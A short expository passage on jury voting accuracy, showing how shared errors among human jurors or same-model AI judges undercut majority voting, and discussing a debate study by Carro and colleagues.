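Suppose each of eleven jurors has an independent 30% chance of being wrong about a question. The majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a common misconception raises each juror's chance of error to 70%, the majority will be wrong about 92% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

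Shared errors are an even bigger problem for juries of AI models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that used the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation of 0.95, ten votes are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.95)). Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

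Carro and colleagues found that majority votes were more accurate than individual human verdicts, but they call their jury results preliminary. Their debaters argued for fixed claims, so the results show how well people judge typical falsehoods, not the most convincing ones a debater could find. A more demanding test would train debaters to win jury votes, then check whether the majority still picks the right answer on questions where most people start with the same wrong intuition.
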